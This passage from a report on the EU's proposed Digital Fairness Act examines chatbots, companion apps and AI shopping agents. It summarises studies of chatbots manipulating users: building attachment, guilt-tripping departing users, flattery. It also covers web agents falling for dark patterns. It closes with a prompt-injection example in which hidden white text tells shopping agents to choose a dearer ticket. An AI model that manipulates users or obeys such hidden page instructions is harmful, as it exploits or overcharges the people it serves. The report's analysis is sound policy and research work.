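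The governments' most relevant statement, the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), predates the proposal. Ministers approved it on 26 February 2026. Agence Europe's *EU27 call on Commission to strengthen consumer protection against misleading online practices* (2026) reports that they called for greater protection of consumers online and referred to misleading and aggressive techniques on platforms. Governments can agree on greater protection more easily than on letting the Commission take over their authorities' largest cases.

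The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the DFA would enter into force in October 2028 and apply from October 2029, after the 12 months that Article 40 allows. The next European elections are due in June 2029, so a delay of much more than half a year could leave the final vote to a new Parliament.

The reform of the CPC Regulation is a separate proposal and could take longer. Sibony and colleagues expect a directly applicable law to help cross-border enforcement, particularly if that reform accompanies it. If the DFA applied first, the blacklist would bind traders in every EU country, but the Commission would lack the procedure to open a case. National authorities would have to enforce the new list under the old cooperation rules until the reform applied.

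## Whether the ban reaches chatbots and AI shopping agents

By October 2029, when the DFA might start to apply, software may do much of people's shopping. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by Christoph Busch, mentions estimates that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself, such as finding and paying for a train ticket. The known blacklist entries mostly describe things people see on a screen. But an agent may never see the screen as a person would, and a chatbot can pressure people without buttons or boxes.

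### Is a chatbot's reply part of an interface?

Article 10 applies to online interfaces, which the DSA defines as any software, including websites and apps. If the DFA's definition is equally broad, a chatbot clearly counts as an online interface. It is less clear whether a trader "designs" or "operates" an interface when a language model generates a sentence that nobody at the company has written or read.

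A company has clearly designed the chatbot's behaviour if its standing instructions tell the model to talk users out of cancelling, or if it trains the model to prefer replies that keep people in the app longer. The case is harder if the model picked up pleading from its general training text without the company noticing. But the general ban does not seem to require intention, and the company still operates the software. A court would probably count a reply that the chatbot gives regularly, though it might hesitate over one odd sentence.

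The rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply even if a reply were not part of an interface, because they are not limited to interfaces. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. European courts would probably reject that argument too, though the ruling does not bind them.

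### How often chatbots manipulate people

In *DarkBench* (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues tested 14 language models from five companies with 660 prompts written to draw out six kinds of behaviour. For example, a prompt might have a lonely user ask the chatbot to be their friend, to see whether it would encourage the attachment. Other language models graded the replies.

The researchers found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The most common pattern was changing the meaning of a text while rewording it, at 79%. The least common was telling users what they wanted to hear, at 13%. Meta's Llama 3 70B tried to build a friendship in 97% of the conversations that tested for this.

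These figures measure what the models did when provoked, so they are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released many newer ones. *DarkBench* also uses "dark pattern" much more broadly than consumer law does. For example, it includes a chatbot distorting a summary of someone's essay, which may not influence a purchase.

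The evidence on companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, is more relevant to the DFA. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp examined 1,200 replies to a user's goodbye, 200 from each of six apps. Five of the apps used emotional pressure in 13.5% to 59% of their replies, with an average of 37%. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie.

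The sixth app, Flourish, never did this, which makes it harder for the other companies to argue that such replies are an unavoidable side effect of the technology.

The researchers then tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much engagement after users said goodbye as neutral ones did. The multiple is probably so large because people who get a neutral farewell mostly leave. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so they may not benefit a company in the long run.

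### Which replies match an entry

In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš names three of the ten listed dark patterns: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one. The second suggests that the list covers some shaming language, but Dolejš paraphrases the entry, and its exact wording could be narrower.

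| What the chatbot does | Closest known entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pleads again after every goodbye | Repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision | Good, if leaving a chat counts as a decision |
| Makes the user feel guilty for leaving | Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | Uncertain, because the entry may cover only refusals of an offer |
| Ignores the goodbye and asks another question | Deliberately making it complicated to refuse | Poor, because the user can close the app |
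| Hints at something the user will miss | None | Left to the general ban |
| Flatters the user or favours its maker's products | None | Left to the general ban or the rules on misleading practices |

The DFA's definition of a transactional decision includes continuing to use a service, which helps it cover chatbot replies that urge departing users to stay. But most of the replies in the study were single messages, which hardly count as repeated attempts. An authority would therefore often have to rely on the general ban and prove that a reply was likely to affect users' decisions. The experiments would help prove this, but the company's own records of how long users stayed after each kind of reply would help more.

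The DFA's rule on addictive features might also apply. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 recognises that certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use. The off switch is easy to define for autoplay but much harder to define for a companion chatbot, whose whole product is conversation. A setting that stops emotional appeals after the user says goodbye would be useful, though the users most attached to the companion may be the least likely to choose it.

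### The AI Act requires significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Consumer law has a similar test, but the AI Act also requires that the technique cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, has the same harm threshold.

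Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical, and its severity, duration and reversibility matter. A companion chatbot that keeps an adult talking for ten more minutes would almost certainly not cause enough harm, but one that draws a depressed teenager away from friends and family over several months might.

The DFA would be easier to use than the AI Act against most commercial pressure by chatbots, because neither its general ban nor its blacklist requires a practice to cause harm. The AI Act's maximum fine is slightly higher, at 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is greater, compared with the 6% that the Commission could impose under the DFA.

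### What the DFA says about shopping agents

Busch and colleagues point out that neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates AI agents that buy things. The DFA would regulate them in Articles 26 and 27 as "automated systems", meaning software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. This definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that the definition could therefore cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, such as a program that reorders washing powder every month.

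Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would bind any trader that offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many shops. When consumers first use the agent, they would have to choose how much it may do alone:

- ask for confirmation of every contract;
- ask only for contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as those above a certain price;
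- buy without asking.

Consumers could change this setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give them the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Article 26 does not cover financial services. Article 27 would relax some information duties where software acts for both sides.

Under the strictest rule, a shopping agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. Legal 500 observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without confirmation, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time it proposed a contract that earned its provider money.

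This seems a sensible way to discourage hidden steering. A shop's own assistant would probably have to ask before almost every purchase, since the shop profits from whatever the assistant proposes. But people who get the same request ten times a week may start approving it without reading, and then the disclosure wouldn't help them much.

### How often agents fall for dark patterns

Article 26 mostly protects the consumer from the agent's provider. A shop can still try to manipulate an agent that acts in the consumer's interest, and experiments suggest that this often works.

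In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Devin Ersoy and colleagues built imitation shops, streaming services and news sites in which they could switch individual dark patterns on and off. When a page contained one dark pattern, the six web agents they tested fell for it 41% of the time on average.

Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang found a higher rate in *DECEPTICON* (2025), which used 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the design favoured in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their choice of designs and tasks, so neither figure is a general rate for online shopping.

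*DECEPTICON* found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible to dark patterns. Companies therefore cannot assume that newer, more capable agents will resist them. Warning agents about the patterns did not reliably protect them either.

*SusBench* (2025), by Longjie Guo and colleagues, compared five AI agents with 29 people by giving both groups tasks on 55 real consumer websites to which the researchers had added dark patterns. Both groups were particularly susceptible to pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted more obvious designs. A pre-ticked insurance box may therefore work about as well on an AI agent as on a person.

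However, Jingyu Tang and colleagues found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) that the causes differ. People gave in through habit and mental shortcuts, whereas agents often failed to recognise a dark pattern, or recognised it and carried on because they put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped agents avoid the designs, but it took mental effort and narrowed people's attention. This partly supports the confirmations in Article 26, provided people do not have to give too many.

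The order in which offers arrive can also affect what agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, buying agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, and responding fast gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. The online grocer whose free delivery option appears four seconds late might therefore gain even more from the delay with agents than with people.

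### Whose decision does the page distort?

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a train ticket and to ask first only if the total exceeds €70. The ticket costs €58, and the site has a pre-ticked box that adds insurance for €8.50. The agent leaves the box ticked and pays €66.50. Because this is below the traveller's limit, Article 26 would not require the agent to ask the traveller first, unless the agent's provider had a conflict of interest.

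The traveller could probably reclaim the €8.50 under the existing rule on pre-ticked extras, because leaving a box ticked is not express consent, whether a person or an agent does it. According to Legal 500, the DFA's recitals also state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights.

An authority that challenged the design under the general ban would have to address the fact that the traveller never saw the page. It could treat the agent as the traveller's tool, so misleading the agent would distort the traveller's decision to buy. An American court took a comparable view in August 2026, when it lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. The court held that, on the evidence before it, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under US computer fraud law.

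But if the agent is only a tool, the seller can argue that a reasonably observant consumer would have chosen a better one or set a lower limit. Courts have little experience judging how carefully an ordinary person supervises software.

The authority has a simpler argument when the design is on an ordinary web page. People use the same page, so the authority can show that it is likely to mislead them and ignore that this particular buyer was a program. The argument fails only for designs that mislead agents but not people. Given the gap between people and agents in *DECEPTICON*, there may be quite a few such designs.

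A blacklist entry would avoid most of this, because the effect on the average consumer would not matter. An invented stock figure is false whether a person or an agent reads it. The seller could still dispute whether the entry covers the practice. An agent that works from screenshots may see only the highlighted button, while one that reads the page's code finds every option. If an entry concerns how a choice appears, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the choice appears that way to people. It should be, since otherwise the same page could be lawful or unlawful depending on the visitor's software.

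The list helps much less against designs that only software can see. A seller could put white text on a white background telling agents to choose the flexible ticket for €66.50. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. No person would see the text, so it could not mislead the average consumer directly. None of the known entries describes this practice. Before the proposal appeared, CERRE warned that EU law protected consumers from dark patterns but gave no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. Parliament and Council could remove the doubt by adding to Article 10 that deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.
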